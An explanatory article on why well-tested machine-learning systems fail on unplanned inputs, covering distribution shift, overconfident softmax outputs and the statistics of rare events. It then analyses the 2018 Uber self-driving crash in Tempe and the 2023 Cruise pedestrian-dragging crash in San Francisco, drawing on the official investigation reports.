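# Unanticipated real-world inputs: face-recognition spoofing with masks, self-driving failures on jaywalking pedestrians, and how such cases are tested for

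## How a well-tested system meets inputs nobody planned for

An unanticipated input is one that the makers of a machine-learning system neither collected examples of nor designed for. Such inputs matter most for systems that move heavy objects or guard valuable ones. A self-driving car has to cope with whatever is on the road, and a phone that unlocks by face has to refuse everyone except its owner, including people who present a fake face. Two cases have become standard examples. In 2017 the security firm Bkav said it had unlocked Apple's Face ID with a mask, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. In engineering, an *edge case* is a rare or unusual situation in which a normally working system may fail, and the *long tail* is the very large set of situations that are each rare but together common.

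Sometimes the makers in such cases tested carelessly, but a system can also fail soon after passing an honest and extensive test. The reasons involve how developers build these systems and some basic probability.

### What a test score covers

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to one category from a fixed list. Developers build it using a large number of images that people have labelled, rather than by writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. A program with that many adjustable numbers could do well just by memorising its training images, so developers hold some labelled images back and test the finished classifier on them. The share it classifies correctly is the test score.

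The classifier has never processed the held-back images, but they are similar to the training images. Developers almost always draw them at random from the same collection as the training images, as Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, meaning that each example is drawn separately from one distribution (a pattern of which inputs occur and how often). If the inputs in use are also drawn from that distribution, the test score is a good estimate of how the classifier will perform. Otherwise, the score is accurate only for inputs like those in the test.

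Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often make the closed-world assumption, which is that training, testing and use all share one distribution. The assumption fails because some situations are too expensive to record, some are too rare, and others, such as a child running in front of a moving car, are too dangerous to stage.

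Even where the assumption holds, a good score can be a low standard. In 2020 the best programs on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, still missed more than one image in a hundred when allowed five guesses per image. Lohn calculated that a program processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach the least demanding failure level in aviation, one failure in a thousand hours. Those ImageNet results are old, and a car does not crash every time its software misreads a frame. Lohn also notes that engineers can build a reliable system out of less reliable parts, but 99% accuracy is still far below what safety engineers usually require.

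### Three ways for the inputs to differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to build and test a system and those it receives in use. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* writes this as p_train ≠ p_test. Three forms of distribution shift need different fixes. Below, x is the input and y is its correct label.

Sometimes the inputs are familiar but their proportions change. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian detector that a company moves to a country with more pedestrians. Each pedestrian looks as before, so p(x|y), the range of appearances within each category, stays the same, but p(y), the frequency of each category, changes.

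The right answer for an ambiguous image depends on how often images contain pedestrians. Suppose a blurred shape appears in 20% of images with a pedestrian and 1% of images without one. In a country where 1 image in 100 contains a pedestrian, the blur means a pedestrian about 17% of the time. In a country where 1 image in 10 does, it means a pedestrian about 69% of the time. A classifier tuned to the first country will ignore shapes that a car should brake for in the second.

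Measurements on text show a similar effect. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that can decline to answer when they are unsure, using a set of user requests that includes some the system cannot handle. Such requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool. When their share rose to 30%, precision (the share of answers that were right) fell to 0.753. Correcting for the exact new proportions brought it back to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

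Some unplanned inputs are familiar things with a new appearance. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y|x), the correct label for a given input, stays the same. The usual example is a vision model trained on daytime images and run at night. Hodge and colleagues add cameras that start to blur, rain heavier than the designers expected, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also includes adversarial examples in this category, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err.

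*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes a hypothetical car's vision system trained only on cars in daylight. At night, the system would see familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, whereas a bicycle would be a kind of object missing from its list of categories.

The technical names for these forms are used inconsistently. Sinha and colleagues use "label shift" to mean a change in class proportions, while Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with the arrival of a new class, so plain descriptions are safer. Another form is concept shift, where the correct label for an unchanged input changes, as when a new law reclassifies a vehicle. It matters less for pedestrians and faces because they keep their labels.

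Lohn tested several models on inputs progressively further from their training data and found that performance declined gradually, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, one unlike those in the training data, makes an error more likely but not certain.

### The forced choice

A bicycle in front of a classifier with no bicycle category still gets a label, because the standard design has no way to withhold one. Suppose the list contains car, pedestrian and billboard. For each image the classifier computes three raw scores, and a function called softmax turns them into percentages. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all three:

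P(billboard) = e^(billboard score) / [e^(car score) + e^(pedestrian score) + e^(billboard score)]

The percentages for the three categories always add up to 100, with no share for "none of these". Suppose a train is crossing the road ahead and the raw scores are 1 for car, 0 for pedestrian and 4.2 for billboard. Raising e to each score gives 2.7, 1.0 and 66.7, so billboard gets 66.7 out of 70.4, or 95%. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025), a set of workshop slides, includes a similar example in which an unknown object is classified as a billboard at 95% and therefore as safe to drive past. That figure is illustrative, not measured, though the mechanism behind it is real.

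The 95% measures how well "billboard" matches compared with the other two options. Subtracting 10 from every raw score gives −9, −10 and −5.8 but leaves the percentages unchanged, because the common factor cancels. An object that matches "billboard" badly, and the other options even worse, can therefore get the same confidence as a clear billboard. Sinha and colleagues observe that softmax outputs often assign high confidence to wrong answers on out-of-distribution data.

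*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that a model should make no prediction for a new class of object. Adding a category called "something else" would require training examples that represent a very wide range of objects. Wang and colleagues found that training on sample outliers worked almost perfectly on small benchmarks but ran into difficulty on large ones, where it was harder to find outliers resembling those in the test.

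### Rare scenes and large fleets

Even without any shift, a model may do badly on rare inputs because its finite training set contained too few of them, as Sinha and colleagues note. Random testing can miss these failures because it also samples too few rare inputs.

Take a scene that makes up 1 in 100,000 of everything a car meets: someone pushing a wardrobe down a traffic lane on a trolley, say. Call that frequency p. The chance that one randomly chosen test scene is something else is 1 − p, and the chance that n independently chosen scenes are all something else is (1 − p)^n. For a test of 50,000 scenes:

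(1 − 0.00001)^50,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

There is therefore a 61% chance that the test contains no wardrobe, yet a fleet that encounters a million scenes a day will encounter the wardrobe about ten times a day. If the scene does appear once in the test and the system fails on it, the score drops by 0.002 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

One such kind of scene would be manageable, but there are many. If a thousand kinds each had this same frequency and none overlapped, together they would make up 1% of driving. The 50,000-scene test would on average miss about 607 of the kinds entirely, while the fleet would meet 10,000 scenes of these kinds every day.

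Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for long-tail scenarios in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Automatic criteria picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total. Waymo drives 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If the same share held, the fleet would cover some 15,000 long-tail miles each quarter, or more than 160 a day. This estimate is rough because the share comes from older logs and counts miles, not scenes. It also depends on engineers' search criteria, which are better at counting the kinds of rare events that someone has already thought of.

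*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, based on state regulatory data. That is about 51,000 a day, so an event that happens on one ride in 100,000 would happen there about every other day.

The formula for the missing scene also limits what a developer can conclude from a test without failures. Let p now be the unknown chance of failure in a single trial. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is again (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

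(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the 95% upper bound p on the failure rate after n independent trials with no failures is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons to use it when reporting operations with zero complications, and stated it for n above 30.

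A clean test on 50,000 scenes is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 6 in 100,000, which would mean 60 failures a day for a system that handles a million scenes daily. Lohn places the least demanding automotive safety level at roughly one failure in a million hours. By the same rule, a developer who wanted to support such a claim by testing alone would need about three million hours without a failure, which is more than 340 years of continuous driving for one car.

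Both calculations assume that test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution the system meets in use. Fifty thousand video frames from a single afternoon amount to far fewer than 50,000 independent trials, because each frame nearly repeats the one before. If the distribution shifts, the bound is no longer justified. *Available Guardrails* states that its formal guarantees apply only to the distribution used for certification.

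### Where to set the threshold

Even when the sensors pick up something odd, the software has to turn a graded signal into a decision, and someone has to choose the threshold. If a car brakes whenever its hazard score passes a threshold, lowering the threshold means the car misses fewer hazards but brakes more often for shadows and plastic bags.

When hazards are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than it catches hazards. Suppose a million scenes contain ten real hazards, and a detector catches nine of them but raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes, or about 10,000 times. Raising the threshold so that only 0.1% of harmless scenes trigger the detector cuts the false alarms to about 1,000, but it may then catch only six hazards. These detector figures are invented, but the imbalance is typical of rare hazards. False alarms can also be dangerous,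 because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend that developers specify both rates, as a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%, rather than ask only for a "robust" detector.

Face recognition has the same trade-off. The software scores how closely the face at the camera matches the stored one, and the phone unlocks if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold produces more *false rejects*, in which the phone stays locked for its owner, perhaps because of new glasses, while a looser one produces more *false accepts*, in which it unlocks for someone else. Reducing both errors takes a better sensor or a better method of comparison.

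A false-accept rate is also an average over some population of faces. If the makers measured it on random strangers, it is poor evidence about a mask built to resemble the owner. And if an attacker can make such a mask and try it ten times, it hardly matters that only one in a billion faces presented to phones is a mask of this kind.

### Four questions to put to every case

The makers of a driving system define its operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they intend it to operate. Their safety claims do not apply outside the ODD.

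Hodge and colleagues' example of a traffic-sign reader shows why the boundary matters. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for the European market. A rare European sign is inside it, but may appear in so few training images that the model never learns it. The model may also misread a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. The remedy for the first failure is to limit where the car drives, for the second to add training images, and for the third to retrain with different settings. Calling all three "unanticipated" hides these differences, which four questions help to identify.

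1. **Was the input in the data?** If the developers had no examples, or almost none, the classifier's output for it is close to a guess, and the test score is no evidence either way.
2. **Did the design provide for it?** Data and design can come apart. Developers may have thousands of images of a thing and no planned response to it, or may have left it off the category list although it appears in the background of half their footage.
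3. **Did an adversary choose it?** If so, its natural frequency is beside the point, and the makers have to ask how much skill, money and access an attack requires.
4. **Was there a fallback?** A fallback is what the system does when it cannot handle an input. Hendrycks (2022), in *Machine Learning Safety*, describes two sorts: flag the unusual example for a person, or proceed carefully under a fail-safe policy.

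The fallback matters because the answers to the other questions will sometimes be bad, however hard the makers work. It is far easier to provide in some products than in others. A phone that cannot match a face can ask for a passcode, which takes a few seconds. Driver-assistance software can return control to the person behind the wheel, but Lohn points out that this option becomes less available as automation increases. The remaining options may be to rely more on another sensor, such as radar, or to slow down and stop, but stopping in a live traffic lane creates a new hazard.

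## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes, 380 feet (116 m) from the nearest crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), and a paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

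The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's logs, which recorded how the software labelled Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

Uber's ATG had mapped the route in advance and allowed its cars to drive it at up to 45 mph, day or night, in any weather except heavy rain or snow. The road was dry and had working street lights. The setting was therefore within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car was meant to operate.

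### Labels and predicted paths

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 m) away, when she was about ten feet out from the median. The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system then tracked her until the crash, with these results:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
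|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car | None |
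| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was approaching a right turn. Fortune (2018), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, said the system classified the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report supersedes both the order of labels and the timing.

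### From a label to a path

ATG's software first labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It then predicted where the object would go, using a goal typical of that label and the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already located it. For example, it generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of traveling along that lane rather than crossing the road, and it could give a bicycle the same goal.

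Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it usually predicted at first that the object would stay where it was. If the label stayed the same at the next observation, the software could predict movement, but it also applied the goal that came with the label. The table therefore shows Herzberg as static at 4.2 seconds and travelling along the left lane at 3.9, then static again at 2.6 and travelling along the left lane at 2.5.

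The road was 51 feet wide there. If the car hit Herzberg near the middle of the right-hand lane, she had walked about 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 metres per second. She would have moved about a metre and a half across the road in the second between the lidar's first detection and the first change of label. This is only an estimate from the lane widths, but it suggests that if the software had kept her earlier positions instead of discarding them, it could have predicted that she would enter the car's lane, even if it never settled on how to classify her.

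The classifier could label an object "other" when it did not fit a familiar category, and it labeled Herzberg this way several times. The second stage then assigned no goal to "other" objects, treated them as static, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, that assumption produced a bad plan. Herzberg, now labelled "other", was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to pass to the right of her even though she was walking from left to right. After 0.3 seconds, her movement made the plan impossible.

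### One second without braking

ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than the software was allowed to use. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or increase faster than 5 m/s³. The second limit is on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as the suddenness of a stop.

On detecting an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, which ATG called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard again and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. ATG told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which would have caused extreme manoeuvres for no reason. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that the system alerted the operator during this second, but according to the NTSB,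 the alert came only when the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

If the car could still avoid the collision within its two limits when the second was up, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and began to slow gradually. ATG had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

These rules left very little room for emergency braking. An emergency, by definition, already required more braking than the rules permitted, and a second later a car at this speed would be about 20 metres closer and need to brake even harder. The car could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had eased during that second, for instance because a pedestrian had stepped back. Otherwise, it depended on the operator.

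The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system that is still under development and produces errors. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, because together they removed protection that a test car on a public road needed.

### How early the prediction had to come

The same two limits determine how much warning the car needed in order to stop. It was travelling at about 20 m/s (44.7 mph). Braking builds up at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 7 m/s², which takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds. In that time:

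speed lost = ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s

distance covered = 20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 25.7 m

The car is then moving at 15.1 m/s and braking at a constant 7 m/s², so the rest of the stop takes:

15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 m

The total is 42 metres, which a car at 20 m/s covers in 2.1 seconds. A correct prediction about 2.1 seconds before impact would therefore have been enough, without breaking either limit or triggering action suppression. The lidar had detected Herzberg about three seconds before that point.

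The calculation ignores delays in the computer and the brakes, which would bring the deadline forward slightly. On the other hand, the car did not have to stop completely. It only had to slow down enough for her to finish crossing. (The NTSB also gives a figure of 2.1 seconds, but that is the time the car would take to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g, the braking that Tempe police calculated it could achieve on that road.)

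Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software finally recognised the emergency, too close to stop within its limits. Braking at 7 m/s², applied instantly, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 18. With the jerk limit in force, the impact speed would have been somewhere between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking would still have been building up for most of the remaining time. ATG later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which shortens the stopping distance at 20 m/s to about 32 metres if the 7 m/s² limit stayed the same.

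### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision-avoidance system, City Safety, warns the driver and then brakes automatically for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever ATG's system was driving. ATG and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between competing commands.

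Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In the simulation, the system detected her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

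Volvo was assessing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. City Safety's pedestrian braking had an upper speed limit of 43 mph, and the Uber car was going slightly faster. But a physical test supports the general result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

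City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before ATG's software recognised the emergency. Most of the benefit would have come from braking without a one-second delay and from being able to brake just to make a crash less severe.

### The operator as the only fallback

City Safety was off and the car's own braking was suppressed, so the car depended on its operator. ATG's procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and step in when necessary. NPR's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) names her as Rafaela Vasquez and reports that police found she was watching an episode of *The Voice*.

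The inward-facing camera showed that the operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about six seconds before impact and ended one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let operators log unusual events, but its data showed she had not touched it at the time.

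The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The dashcam video, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, is much darker than the scene was. When police returned four nights later at the same hour, the officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet (194 m) away.

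Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. People who supervise a machine become less attentive as it gets more reliable, so they are worse at noticing the failures that do occur. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*, and the NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation and shipping. ATG had made complacency more likely in autumn 2017, when it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It also had reason to know that operators were using their phones, because it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though its managers seldom checked the recordings.

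The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that ATG contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

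In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ranking of causes. He argues that the NTSB correctly describes the loss of vigilance as an inevitable result of repeating the same route, then inexplicably makes the operator the main cause. He has a point, because the NTSB itself says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Yet streaming a television programme goes well beyond a wandering mind, and the NTSB treated an earlier 26.5-second look at the console as deliberate. The ranking matters little for the design of the car, because a fallback that depends on constant human attention, with no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, is weak whoever is to blame.

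Uber faced no criminal charges, according to Streetsblog (2019), and settled with Herzberg's family out of court. In November 2019 prosecutors were reportedly still considering charges against Vasquez. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### What Uber changed

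ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. ATG resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

By then ATG had changed most of the mechanisms involved. The software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. ATG had removed action suppression, and the car would brake hard to lessen the impact of a crash it could not prevent. ATG had also moved its radars to another frequency so that City Safety could stay on. Each car again carried two operators, and a chime sounded if a camera detected that the one in the driver's seat had looked away for several seconds. A new safety department, separate from the development teams, took over training and operational safety.

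ATG then ran a September 2018 version of the software on a simulation of the crash. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than four seconds left. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because ATG ran the test itself and engineers who have just studied a crash can be expected to write software that handles it. ATG also said that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. At 25 mph, the car can stop in about 11 metres under the new limits, so it has far more time to confirm that a hazard is real than it had in Tempe.

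### Could the car recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk?

When the NTSB released its working documents in November 2019, many news reports gave a simple explanation of the crash. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted a statement in one of the documents that the car lacked "the capability to classify an object as a pedestrian" unless the object was near a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum repeated the claim as fact. *Blind Spot*, an item in a machine-learning newsletter, went further and described a nearby crosswalk as one of the features the model used to classify pedestrians.

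The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the working document on how the driving system functioned, does not contain the quotation. It says that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted her goal, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The final report has nearly the same sentence. This wording can easily be read to mean that the missing crosswalk prevented the correct label.

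However, a passage in both documents implies that the software could classify people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians. It gave such pedestrians no explicit goal, but might still predict a path for them from their observed speed and direction if it continually classified them as pedestrians. The final report adds that this path could cross the road midblock. In the analysis section, the NTSB states that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking.

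The final report therefore better supports a narrower explanation, that the absence of a crosswalk affected the goal the software assigned to a pedestrian, while its changing labels for Herzberg were a separate failure. The NTSB does not explain that failure beyond observing that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

The fleet's record also favours the narrower explanation, though not conclusively. By the time of the crash, ATG's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times. If they had been unable to recognise anyone away from a crosswalk, they should have had repeated dangerous encounters with pedestrians, and more of them than if they failed only when the labels kept changing. Operators could have hidden some of these encounters by braking in time, perhaps leaving only a note on the tablet.

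### Missing data or missing design?

The crash may have been a case of distribution shift, in which the classifier's labels were unreliable because the image was unlike its training images. Herzberg was wearing a dark coat and walking side-on to the car at night, next to a bicycle with no side reflectors. In the recording from the driving system's forward camera, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The classifier's labels flipped between vehicle, bicycle and "other", as one might expect if it had been trained on few images of people pushing bicycles in the dark. ATG's later software labelled her correctly, which suggests that the earlier version had failed to use information the sensors provided.

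This is plausible, but the public record does not establish it. The NTSB's account does not describe ATG's training images, which may have included very few or thousands of people pushing bicycles at night. The improvement in the later software does not settle the question either, since ATG had also changed how the system combined sensor data.

The evidence for a design omission is much stronger. As the NTSB points out, people cross roads away from crosswalks all the time. After the crash, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in a day on about 500 feet of this road, although the stretch has no sidewalk. A musical event nearby probably inflated the count. The median had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to walk, with signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk. If only one trip in a thousand encountered someone crossing midblock, 50,000 trips would have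 produced about 50 encounters.

ATG knew about the risk. Its operator training included jaywalking pedestrians, simulated with motorised dummies on a closed track, even though its software assigned such pedestrians no goal. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, though elsewhere the final report says "occasionally". Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Knowles of the *Washington Post* that even the most junior driver knows to expect people outside crosswalks.

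ATG had anticipated crossings like Herzberg's and had partly provided for them, through the rule for people whom the software consistently labelled as pedestrians. The NTSB found that ATG did not adequately manage an "anticipated safety risk".

As the distribution-shift reading holds, the failure may well have begun with an unfamiliar input, which caused the labels to keep changing and the design to fail. Even so, keeping the tracking history when labels change looks like a more dependable repair than improving the classifier. With that history, the software could have detected Herzberg's steady movement across the road well before the 2.1-second deadline, even with the same unreliable classifier. With a perfect classifier and the rest of the design unchanged, the software would have treated her as a pedestrian without a goal, for whom it "might" predict a crossing. Keeping the history would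 also cover objects that nobody had thought to include in the training data, such as the wardrobe on a trolley, whereas adding pictures of people pushing bicycles would mainly have helped the software recognize that one case.

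## San Francisco 2023, Santa Monica and Dallas 2026: later collisions with pedestrians

Uber's software never consistently classified Elaine Herzberg. Five years later, a driverless car in San Francisco correctly classified and tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute but still ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and had nobody on board to take over.

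Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the explanation must lie in how Cruise designed the system. Cruise paid for the analysis, and Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) warned that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published version is heavily redacted. However, the timings come from the car's own recordings, and several findings are unflattering to Cruise.

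### What the Cruise car tracked before the impact

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove across the intersection. On the far side, a woman was using the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

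| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Lidar detects the woman; software labels her a pedestrian | Slowing for the red light |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 |
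| 0 | Front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| +0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| +1.78 | Car stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | Car sets off again | Rises to 7.7 |
| +5.8 | Software detects a wheel-speed discrepancy and orders a stop | Not given |
| +8.8 | Car stops for good | 0 |

The software had predicted where both the Nissan and the woman would go, and the two predicted paths came to overlap. But when it planned its own route, it checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the Cruise car kept accelerating for more than two seconds.

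Exponent counted this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor, yet concluded that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own braking figures. It calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brakes, the car could have stopped in time if the software had requested braking 0.78 seconds before the second collision. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before that collision, which left the software about 2.1 seconds to respond. The redacted pages may contain an explanation, but by the published figures, a car that braked promptly for a collision in the next lane would have missed her.

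A human driver would have had much less chance of avoiding her. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and then need more than a second to stop from this speed. Exponent's judgment that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too is therefore convincing, but it is little help in deciding what a computer should manage.

Within a second of the first collision, the software began to lose track of the woman. A body tumbling over the roof of a car probably looks unlike almost any pedestrian in a training set, so this part of the crash may well have involved an out-of-distribution input. The self-driving car braked anyway, because its sensors had registered that something was in the space ahead. The design was better than Uber's in this respect, but the car still acted too late. The woman landed at the last moment when braking could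 have prevented contact, and the car took another half-second to start braking.

### Why it drove on

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and chose a programmed response. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was.

As a precaution, Cruise's software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person, even if it could not classify it. Exponent therefore ruled out the flickering labels as a cause of what happened next.

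The software misidentified where the car had hit the woman. It worked out which side of the car had been hit from tracking data recorded just before the impact, when she was lying on the road, largely hidden from the relevant lidar sensors. They could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This called for a milder response than a frontal impact, so the car was to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying there.

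The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's digital map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove on to find a better one, with the woman underneath. With a correct map, it might have stayed where it was even though the software had misclassified the collision.

One of the car's side cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped dragging her only because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which a routine malfunction check treated as a fault and ordered an immediate stop.

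### The rare event and the programmed response

Vehicles rarely throw a pedestrian in front of another car, as the Nissan did. Cruise's engineers could have planned for the much more general problem of a car hitting something and not knowing where that object is, even without foreseeing this kind of collision.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, since a car standing in a live lane can cause another crash. But a car that pulls over when it should have stayed put can drag a person along the road, which is much worse than needlessly blocking a lane until somebody moves the vehicle. The software should therefore require good evidence of where the struck object is before moving the car. Here it relied on a track that had been unreliable for about two seconds.

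Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what it was. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judged that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some.

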